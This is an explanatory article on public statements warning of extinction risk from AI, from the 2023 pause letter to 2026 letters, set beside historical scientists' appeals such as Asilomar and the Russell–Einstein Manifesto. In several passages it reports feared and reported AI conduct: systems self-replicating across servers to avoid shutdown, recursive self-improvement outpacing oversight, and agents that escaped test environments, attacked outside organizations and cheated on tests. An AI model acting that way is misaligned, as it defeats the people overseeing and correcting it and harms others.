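# Open letters and expert statements warning of extinction risk from AI

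## The main statements, their texts and their organizers

Scientists, company executives and other public figures have signed short public statements warning that advanced AI could kill every human being or slip out of human control. These statements began to appear in large numbers in 2023, and three have drawn most of the attention. The pause letter, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The extinction statement, published by the non-profit Center for AI Safety in May 2023, is a single sentence that places the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Superintelligence Statement, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, with two conditions for lifting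 the ban.

### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March. Its central request is that all AI laboratories "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. For the claim that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, the letter's notes cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper by Microsoft researchers on early experiments with the model.

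The public first saw the letter about a week after its formal date. On 29 March Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, among them Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the embargoed letter reached social media before the institute was ready, with some false signatures. The institute also said that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. Bengio holds the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign.

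The authors wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing them, so that any system built to those protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A list of longer-term requests follows:

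- new regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large stocks of computing power
- watermarks that help people tell synthetic material from real
- auditing, certification and liability for harm
- public money for safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

Most AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue. The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4", but on 31 March the institute suggested measuring this by the total computation used in a training run.

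The letter also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of the computing power they used. The letter then stated, "That point is now."

The letter does not contain the word "extinction". The closest passages are two of its four rhetorical questions, about whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether to risk losing control of civilization. The other two are about propaganda and the automation of jobs. Someone worried only about disinformation or employment could therefore have signed the letter, so a signature does not necessarily show concern about extinction.

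The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014 and has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. Its stated purpose is to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks. AI is the largest part of its work, but its *FLI Open Letters* also lists appeals against nuclear weapons and against weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Besides organizing letters, the institute commissions polls, grades AI companies on their safety practices and campaigns for legislation.

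### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a 22-word statement. It says that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside" work on other dangers to whole societies, and it gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The center chose not to call for a pause or a law, or to address the statement to anyone, which made it much easier to sign than the letter published two months earlier.

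The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the chief executives of three leading laboratories near the top of its signatories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three appears in the pause letter's published selection of prominent signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, also signed, as did Russell. Other signatories included executives from Microsoft and Google, professors at Chinese universities, scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. The centre noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter* reported hundreds of signatories on the first day.

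The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that experts, journalists and policymakers were discussing many risks from AI, but people could still find it hard to speak up about the most severe ones. The one-sentence statement was meant to make this easier and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and also knows that the others know it. A researcher who privately fears extinction from AI but expects colleagues to laugh can see from the list of signatories that other experts share the concern.

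The headline of the Center for AI Safety's press release went further than the statement, putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed that reducing the risk deserves priority alongside nuclear war. They did not estimate the probability of extinction or claim that the two dangers are equally large. The statement's page has since been renamed *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, but the sentence the signatories endorsed is unchanged.

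The Center for AI Safety, founded in 2022, is younger than the Future of Life Institute and focuses more on AI. It describes its mission as reducing societal-scale risks from AI through research, advocacy and "field-building", which means bringing more people into AI safety work and supporting them. It runs a computing cluster and publishes a newsletter. In 2023 its director, Dan Hendrycks, compared the debate he wanted to the conversations nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed.

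### The Superintelligence Statement

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another, much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it. There must be "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support the project, which the statement calls "buy-in". The statement does not name anyone to judge whether either condition has been met.

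In a paragraph of context above the statement, the institute notes that many leading AI companies had the stated goal of building superintelligence within the coming decade. It lists the concerns this had raised, from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to national security and, last, "even potential human extinction". The sentence that people sign does not mention extinction. The paragraph also borrows, almost word for word, the Center for AI Safety's aim of creating common knowledge among "experts and public figures", though the shared position is now opposition to a rush to superintelligence. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety grouped the new statement with its own from 2023 and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

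Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed again. The institute also gathered signatures from people who seldom appear together: Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal adviser on AI Paolo Benanti, evangelical leaders, Prince Harry and Meghan, and five Nobel laureates. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* put the number of signatories at launch at more than 800. On the same day, the institute released a national poll that was directly relevant to the condition of public buy-in. In the poll, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

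Even the people promoting the statement described it differently. In the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quoted the institute's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, as saying that experts "want to ban it". In the same release, Russell said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and amounted to requiring adequate safety measures. The text supports both readings, because it forbids development now but would in principle let a company proceed if it showed that its system was safe and won public support.

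Sources give several dates, including two that are not the day of the launch. The institute's web copy of the press release is dated 27 March 2026, and a list of letters by the Future of Life Institute gives 22 September 2025.

### The terms and the feared routes

In these texts, extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI kills all human beings. Catastrophe is broader, since a disaster could kill a large part of humanity and leave survivors who rebuild. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so GPT-4 qualified in March 2023 but has long since been surpassed. On the statement's own page, the institute defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release has "most". Signatories saw the stricter wording. The difference matters because a system that outperforms everyone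 at most tasks might still need people for the rest.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. If each generation shortens the work on the next, progress could become too fast for the people who are supposed to check it. Employees of AI companies put this worry at the centre of their Pacing statement of July 2026, which the blogger Zvi reproduced at length in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They see a real risk that capabilities race ahead "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Scientists had already proposed that an AI system must not upgrade itself, or any other AI system, unless people expressly agree and take part in the work. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) takes up this principle and points out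 that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. It also proposes safeguards, including that developers should still understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested once AI does much of that work.

Signatories fear that AI could cause extinction in two ways, through loss of control or deliberate misuse. Control is lost when a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment, and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. According to SciTechDaily, leading AI scientists warned that such a system could gain people's trust, acquire resources, influence important decision-makers and copy itself across servers around the world so that nobody could intervene. In deliberate misuse, a person or state that intends harm uses AI to get a weapon that would otherwise be out of reach. The Future of Life Institute gave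 the example of a 2022 experiment in which a model meant for designing medicines could generate new biochemical weapons. Fortune (2024) reported that a group of scientists, including three Turing Award winners, warned of "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity" from either loss of control or misuse. None of the three central texts explains how such a catastrophe would kill everyone, which is the least developed part of the argument.

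### The wider series

The three texts belong to a longer series that goes back at least to January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on research priorities. The letter was hopeful: it predicted huge benefits from AI and called for research on how to reap them while "avoiding potential pitfalls".

The scientists' later texts were more detailed. "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", a short paper by Bengio, Hinton and some two dozen colleagues, came out in October 2023 and was later revised and published in the journal *Science*. They wanted governments to have measures ready, including licensing for the development of the most capable systems and the power to halt it when worrying capabilities appear. Senior Chinese and Western scientists have also produced a statement at each meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Venice in September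 2024, according to Slashdot's *AI Pioneers Call for Protections Against 'Catastrophic Risks'*, the participants proposed national AI safety authorities that would register AI systems and agree on red flags, such as a system that copies itself or deliberately deceives people.

Employees of AI companies also issued statements. The Right to Warn letter of June 2024 asked for better protection for whistleblowers. It came from thirteen people, eleven of them current or former OpenAI staff, according to Lebanon24's *في رسالة مفتوحة... عاملون في أكبر شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذرون من مخاطرها*. Two years later, the Pacing statement had more than 1,200 names on its second day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). State legislators took up pacing on 3 September 2026 in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety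 Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). The statement opens with reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies, which the legislators call a "warning shot".

Two declarations from March 2026 are borderline cases for this series. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) are mostly organizations, ranging from the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to the Congress of Christian Leaders. Its subject is whether AI will replace people or serve them. The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior public figures, issued *各国政府必须立即采取行动，为公共利益管理人工智能* ("Governments must act now to govern AI in the public interest", 2026) with Bengio, Russell and several scholars better known for work on AI's present harms. It does not mention extinction or superintelligence. The signatories warn that biological, chemical and nuclear risks could be catastrophic,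 but they give as much space to surveillance, discrimination and data centres' water use.

The newest text is the scientists' letter of October 2026, which, unlike most of the others, responded to actual accidents. During the summer, AI agents had broken out of the closed environments in which companies were testing them and had attacked outside organizations, including the software platform Hugging Face. A University of Toronto professor quoted in iXBT's *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026) said that fears about such escapes had directly prompted the letter. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported the letter on 13 October, and dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* gave the exact number of signatories as 463. The signatories ask developers to start by "air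 gapping" any model capable of cyberattacks, which means isolating it from the internet and other outside networks. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, they blame some of the incidents on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that better procedures could have prevented.

| Date | Statement | Organizer | Signatories | Request |
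|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence | Future of Life Institute | AI researchers and others | Research on gaining AI's benefits and avoiding its pitfalls |
| October 2023 | "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" | The paper's authors | About two dozen academics | More safety research; licensing and the power to halt development |
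| From October 2023 | International Dialogues on AI Safety | A recurring meeting of scientists | Senior scientists from China, the United States, Britain, Canada, Singapore and elsewhere | At Venice in 2024: national safety authorities, registration of AI systems and shared red flags (Slashdot) |
| June 2024 | Right to Warn letter | AI company employees | Thirteen current and former employees (Lebanon24) | Protection for employees who raise concerns |
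| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI | More than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state | An international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do |
| 4 March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | A coalition that includes the Future of Life Institute | Unions, religious bodies and campaign groups of left and right | AI that serves people and does not replace them |
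| 27 March 2026 | The Elders' declaration | The Elders | Former heads of state and government, scientists and scholars | Urgent government action on AI, with a role for the United Nations |
| 28 July 2026 | Pacing statement | AI company employees | More than 1,200 employees, including senior executives (Nolan) | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development |
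| 3 September 2026 | Joint statement of state legislators | Sponsors of state frontier AI laws | The lead lawmakers behind three state laws | A pacing framework that the laboratories agree among themselves |
| October 2026 | Scientists' letter on containment | Academic researchers | 463 AI experts from 34 countries (dpa-AFX) | Air gapping by default, an international standards body, and a register of containment failures that becomes public |

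This table omits "We Must Act Now" because the letter is about employment rather than extinction. More than 200 economists, AI researchers and Nobel laureates signed it in July 2026, along with executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It resembles the extinction statement in its brevity and in the kind of people who signed. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) repeats a description of it as the loudest warning yet about AI and jobs.

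## Scientists' public warnings before AI and their results

When critics asked whether anyone had ever done what the pause letter demanded, the Future of Life Institute named the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for combining DNA from different organisms. The Nobel laureates who met near Rome in July 2026 pointed to a 1955 manifesto against the hydrogen bomb. Commentators cite several other cases. Governments ignored some of these appeals and did part of what the scientists wanted in others, though they usually had reasons of their own.

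| Document | Date | Signatories | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report | 11 June 1945 | 7 scientists in Chicago | Demonstrate the atomic bomb on uninhabited ground before any use against Japan |
| Szilard petition | 17 July 1945 | 70 scientists in Chicago | No use of the bomb unless Japan has seen detailed surrender terms and refused them |
| Russell–Einstein Manifesto | 9 July 1955 | 11, nearly all Nobel laureates | Governments should settle disputes without war; scientists should meet to assess the danger |
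| Göttingen declaration | 12 April 1957 | 18 West German physicists | West Germany should renounce nuclear weapons |
| Pauling petition | May 1957 to January 1958 | More than 9,000 scientists on delivery, about 11,000 in the end | An international agreement to stop nuclear tests |
| Berg letter | July 1974 | 11 biologists | Put off two types of DNA experiment until the hazards are better understood |
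| World Scientists' Warning to Humanity | November 1992 | About 1,700 scientists | Reduce environmental damage and stabilize population |
| Second Notice | November 2017 | 15,364 scientists from 184 countries | The same, with a longer list of measures |

### The atomic bomb in 1945

The two documents of 1945 came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, one of the sites of the American bomb project. Both were secret, so the scientists could persuade officials but not put public pressure on them. James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate in physics, chaired a committee that argued that if the United States made a surprise attack on Japan, it would lose the trust it needed for international control of atomic weapons, and an arms race would follow. The committee guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead.

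Franck took the report to Washington in June for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Stimson's advisers had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Four physicists advising them, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. There is no good evidence that Stimson read the report. Leo Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, then wrote a petition to President Truman. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, kept it until 1 August, five days before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima, and Truman probably never saw it.

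It is also uncertain how well the signatures on Szilard's petition reflected opinion in the laboratory. Its director polled 150 of the scientists that July, and the largest group, 46 percent, chose a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender before full use of the weapon. That option could be interpreted in several ways, and some who chose it might not have signed the petition.

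The scientists had more success after the war, once they could speak openly. In *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), the historian Alice Kimball Smith described how they organized, lobbied Congress and helped defeat a bill that would have left the military with substantial influence over atomic energy. Congress put a civilian commission in charge in 1946. International control, which Franck's committee had cared about most, failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about when the committee had expected a rival to catch up, but the committee's forecast had not affected the decision it was meant to inform.

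### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash

The philosopher Bertrand Russell presented the Russell–Einstein Manifesto to the press in London in July 1955. Albert Einstein had signed it in April, a few days before he died. The manifesto is closer to the extinction statement than any of the other older texts. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race" and acknowledged that no expert called the worst outcome certain.

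Unlike the AI statements, the Russell-Einstein Manifesto also explained how everyone might die. A hydrogen bomb throws up radioactive particles that drift far beyond the target, and enough bombs might poison the whole world. Readers had in mind an American test in the Pacific in March 1954, which had contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

Governments did not give up war, but the signatories had also asked scientists to meet. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries did so in July 1957 in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. It grew into a series of meetings where scientists from both sides of the Cold War talked privately and then reported to people in their own governments.

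The political scientist Matthew Evangelista traced some of the results in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), including those in the test ban negotiations. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that could detect underground explosions without foreign inspectors living on site. In December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy and also offered two or three inspections a year. Kennedy's negotiators wanted more, the two sides never agreed on a number, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests. Of the AI texts, the statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety have the most in common with Pugwash, since they also come from recurring meetings of scientists from rival powers.

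### The Göttingen declaration

In April 1957 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery. Eighteen of the country's leading physicists responded a week later with a public declaration. They included Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission, and Werner Heisenberg. They asked the country to renounce nuclear weapons and pledged that none of them would help to make, test or use one. The pledge gave the declaration more force than most open letters have, because West Germany would have needed people like them to build a bomb.

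Adenauer met several of the physicists within days. The episode did not hurt him with voters, who gave his party and its Bavarian ally an absolute majority that September. In March 1958 parliament voted to equip the army with weapons able to carry nuclear warheads, though the warheads stayed in American custody. Historians credit the physicists with helping to start that spring's mass protests.

West Germany never built its own nuclear weapons, but the declaration does little to explain why. Adenauer had promised his allies in 1954 not to manufacture them on German soil, and the country later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty under strong pressure from the superpowers.

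### Pauling's petition and the test ban

The nuclear test ban looks like the clearest success. The American chemist Linus Pauling wrote his appeal to end testing in May 1957, and he and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, delivered the signatures to the United Nations in January 1958. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that November, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It took effect on 10 October, the day the Nobel Committee announced Pauling's Peace Prize.

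India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt to testing before the petition, in April 1954, weeks after the accident in the Pacific. Measurements of fallout then kept public attention on testing. The body stores strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout, in bone, and laboratories found it in milk and later in children's teeth. Parents could understand this danger without having to trust the petition's signatories.

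The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev and gave them a motive to reach some visible agreement. Kennedy also hoped that a test ban would hinder China's efforts to build a bomb. The treaty was easy to check because each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory.

Historians disagree about how to divide the credit. In *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), Lawrence Wittner gave a large share to the worldwide movement against nuclear weapons, which included Pauling's petition, and argued that public pressure pushed reluctant governments into the 1958 moratorium. Accounts centred on diplomacy give more weight to the missile crisis and to China.

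The 1963 treaty banned the nuclear tests that put fallout into milk but permitted underground ones. Most nuclear tests in history took place after 1963, so the treaty did little to slow the arms race. Public alarm about fallout and the difficulty of verifying an underground ban would both explain why the ban was only partial better than a general plea for disarmament would. Pauling deserves some credit for turning fallout into a political issue, but nobody can say how much later the treaty would have come without him.

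In 1960 a Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling to explain how he had collected so many signatures for the petition, because it suspected that communists had organized the effort. He refused to name the people who had helped him.

### The two warnings to humanity

Environmental scientists gathered far more signatures, but their warnings have achieved much less. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, organized the 1992 warning, and most living Nobel laureates in the sciences signed it. In the Second Notice, published in the journal *BioScience* in 2017, the ecologist William Ripple and colleagues checked what had happened to each of the original concerns. Only the ozone layer had clearly improved. Forests and wild animal populations had shrunk, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels had risen by around 60 percent.

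Even the improvement was not a result of the first warning. In 1987, five years before the warning appeared, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy ozone. They also signed the United Nations climate convention in June 1992, five months before the warning.

"World Scientists' Warning to Humanity: A Second Notice" (2017) had about nine times as many signatories as the 1992 original, but it is hard to find a policy that changed because of it. This counts against the idea that more signatures produce results. The scientists were asking nearly every government, industry and household to change its behavior, and no particular person or institution could grant that request.

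### Asilomar step by step

The Berg letter was different in almost every respect. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another and multiply the result in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues objected that an escaped strain might spread cancer. In June 1973 scientists at a research conference voted to raise such hazards with the US National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to form a committee.

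The committee's letter appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 1974. The eleven signatories included Berg, as well as Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main method. They asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment. One type gave bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not have naturally. The other joined bacterial DNA to DNA from viruses that cause cancer or infect animals. The signatories also urged caution about inserting animal DNA into bacteria. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and consider guidelines. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium in the seven months before the conference.

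About 140 scientists from a dozen or so countries met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975, with journalists present. They argued for three days, and some, including James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to drop the restrictions. On the third evening, a group of lawyers explained that researchers and universities could face lawsuits if an experiment made someone ill. Several accounts say this warning focused the discussion. The organizers worked through the night on a compromise.

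They proposed grading experiments by estimated risk and matching each grade to a level of containment. Containment combined physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, with weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They would still postpone a few of the most dangerous experiments. Most participants accepted the proposal on the last morning. The conference ended the moratorium and let most of the work go ahead under these conditions.

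The NIH advisory committee held its first meeting the next day. Turning the principles into guidelines took sixteen months. The NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. An institution that ignored the guidelines could lose its federal grants, but compliance was voluntary for private companies. In 1977 Congress considered several bills to make the guidelines binding on everyone and passed none. From the end of 1978 the NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence accumulated that the feared hazards were slight.

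The Future of Life Institute describes this history less precisely. It says that in the 1960s and 1970s scientists "had halted experiments using recombinant DNA technology" because of hazards. The technique did not exist in the 1960s, and the halt applied to two named types of experiment. The institute's claims that the rules built trust and that biotechnology then made rapid progress are better supported.

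It is harder to judge how much the rules improved safety. No serious accident followed, but the hazards may have been too slight to cause one even without the rules. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that the scientists kept control of the problem by defining it narrowly, as one of laboratory safety. They set biological weapons aside. Soviet scientists took part in the conference while their government was secretly building a weapons programme that would use the same techniques, and voluntary restraint among academics did nothing to stop it.

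### The same conditions in AI

The moratorium and the guidelines were workable because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of those laboratories relied on the same public funder, and it was clear which experiments the signatories meant.

AI still meets the first condition, a small field, at least for the most capable systems. The Future of Life Institute described the pause letter as addressed to "a very small pool of actors", and few organizations have the money and computing power to train a frontier model. But a small field helps only if the people in it agree. Berg, Cohen and Boyer asked for a halt to work they could have done themselves. The pause letter's prominent signatories did not include the heads of the three leading laboratories, and academics who signed, such as Stuart Russell, had no large training runs of their own to stop.

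AI has no equivalent of the NIH. Investors and large technology companies pay for frontier AI and expect a return, and no agency can cut off the budget of any laboratory that breaks a rule. A government could try to enforce rules by controlling the supply of advanced chips, but that would require a new law and agreement from other countries, whereas the NIH only had to attach terms to grants it was already making.

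The third condition is partly met. Developers know roughly in advance how much computation a training run will use, so a rule could use the institute's proposed measure. But the biologists chose their experiments based on why each might be dangerous. A toxin gene in a gut bacterium, for example, is alarming because the bacterium might infect someone. Computation measures the size of a training run and gives only a rough idea of what the finished system will be able to do. A company can also make an existing model more capable through better tools and further training without crossing the threshold.

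Competition makes it harder to pause research. Biologists who waited in 1974 risked losing a discovery to a rival, but Genentech, the first company built on recombinant DNA, was not founded until 1976. The Future of Life Institute believed that AI laboratories would like to pause but "might feel competitive pressure" to continue. It hoped a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure, but they made no such commitment.

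Containment may be the part of Asilomar that best applies to AI. In their letter of October 2026, scientists requested air gapping, which is a form of containment. The comparison is still imperfect. The biologists could weaken their bacteria and still do the experiment, but an AI agent that can break out of a test environment is dangerous because of the same skills its developers are trying to measure.

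Asilomar shows that researchers can voluntarily stop work and resume it under rules. It is much weaker evidence that competing companies would do the same because other people asked them to.

### The Nobel laureates in 2026

Scientists' tradition of warning about nuclear weapons extended to AI at the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, which met from 14 to 16 July 2026, first in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo and then at Rome's city hall. In *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, Clarke (2026) counted more than 200 participants, among them AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A similar assembly in Chicago a year earlier was about preventing nuclear war, though its participants also asked states for more dialogue on the scientific, legal and military implications of AI. The Rome assembly gave AI and nuclear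 war equal prominence.

Reports give separate figures for attendance and signatures. Taboada and Torres Fonseca (2026) reported in *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration* that more than 30 laureates had gathered, while Diaz-Maurin (2026) reported in *AI for peace* that "over a dozen" laureates signed on 16 July. The signatories included Juan Manuel Santos, the former president of Colombia, and the Congolese surgeon Denis Mukwege. The presence of AI company staff does not mean that their employers endorsed the text.

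*Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), which most reports call the Rome Declaration, sets out six principles. Two of its requests bear directly on the development of advanced AI. The laureates want governments, companies and international organizations to make a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" possible through verification and evaluations. They also say nobody should begin "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without the means to monitor such systems and, if necessary, halt them. Both requests are softer than the pause letter's demand. The text specifies no length or threshold for the slowdown, and a company that keeps a few people in the research process could say its work is not fully automated.

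The laureates are more exact about nuclear weapons. They propose a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control and launch them, and they insist that a machine must never make the final decision to launch. As in 1955, it is clear how the harm could happen. AI could leave leaders less time to judge whether an alarm is false, or make that judgement for them. Negotiators would still have to agree on what counts as "reckless".

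ICN's *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI* reports that the declaration closes with a line from the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, "remember your humanity, and forget the rest", and that the physicist David Gross repeated it at the signing. British Pugwash, the national branch of the movement that grew out of the manifesto, published a copy of the declaration with a link for others to sign.

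It is too early to look for results. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quoted, called the declaration "a useful starting point" and said its value would depend on governments turning the principles into rules. The manifesto's history supports him, since its lasting result was the series of meetings that followed.

A second gathering of laureates in Rome, the World Summit of Nobel Peace Laureates, ran from 2 to 4 December 2026. Mikhail Gorbachev helped start these summits in 1999, according to Adnkronos' *Ai*. The twentieth was on AI and peace, and Stuart Russell was listed as a speaker. WLTV's *Nobel Peace Prize winners meet in Rome* reported that the organizers planned to present the laureates' final declaration on the last day, along with one by young participants. Reports from 1 to 3 December predate the laureates' declaration and contain only the views of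 individuals, so they do not establish what the laureates jointly declared.

The laureates asked for quite different things. ANSA's *'Regolamentare l'IA', l'appello dei Premi Nobel dal summit di Roma* reports that Shirin Ebadi, the Iranian lawyer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2003, called for precise laws to stop anyone using AI to make weapons or any other tool "capable of annihilating our existence". Kailash Satyarthi, the Indian campaigner against child labour, asked technology companies to send their engineers to meet children and poor communities. The Russian editor Dmitry Muratov proposed a Christmas truce in the war in Ukraine.

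Joseph Gerson, co-president of the International Peace Bureau, made the clearest reference to extinction at a press conference the day before the summit. WLTV reported that he listed AI with nuclear weapons and climate change as an immediate existential threat and mentioned estimates of up to a 20 percent chance of human extinction. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia proposed at the same press conference that governments hold a world summit on new technologies, modelled on the climate summits, according to Interris' *Premi Nobel per la Pace per governare l'Intelligenza Artificiale*.

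## A single sentence or a list of demands

An organizer who wants people as varied as the peace laureates in Rome to sign the same statement has to leave out most of what each of them cares about. The three central AI texts differ greatly in how much they leave out.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a signatory accepts | About two dozen claims and requests | One claim, which assumes that AI could cause extinction and that people can reduce the risk | A prohibition and two conditions for lifting it |
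| Demand | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None | Ban the development of superintelligence |
| Who should act | AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories are too slow | Nobody named | Nobody named, though a prohibition implies governments |
| What would end the measure | No stated end, only a minimum of six months | Nothing to end | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |

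The number of separate points in the pause letter depends on how finely one divides it. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause, safety protocols, governance measures and a redirection of AI research. It also made several claims about the situation, including that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" and that not even the developers could reliably control what they were building. Signatories also agreed that unelected technology leaders must not make decisions about AI development. Near the end, the letter states that society has paused dangerous technologies before, and its notes cite human cloning and eugenics as examples.

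The Center for AI Safety made a similar comparison in its newsletter. It described its own statement as an attempt to establish a consensus, the pause letter as a call for a specific policy on a clear time frame, and the 2025 text as a combination of a consensus and a call for action.

### The price of another claim

Suppose 80 percent of a group accepts any given claim, views on different claims are independent, and people sign only if they accept every claim. The share who can sign a text with *n* claims is then 0.8 to the power of *n*, which is 80 percent for one claim, 51 percent for three, and about 33 percent for five. For 24 claims, roughly the number in the pause letter, it is about half of one percent.

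Real opinions are related, which makes the loss smaller. Someone who believes that AI laboratories are in a dangerous race will probably also want outside audits. If three quarters of the group are worried about AI and have a 95 percent chance of accepting each claim, while the rest have a 35 percent chance, each claim still has 80 percent support, but now about 58 percent of the group can sign all five. If exactly the same people accepted every claim, the share would stay at 80 percent however many claims the text made.

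Conflicting opinions can further reduce the number of signatories. A call for a six-month pause may put off both people who oppose any pause and people who think six months is far too short. If a different fifth of the group objected to each of five claims, nobody could sign.

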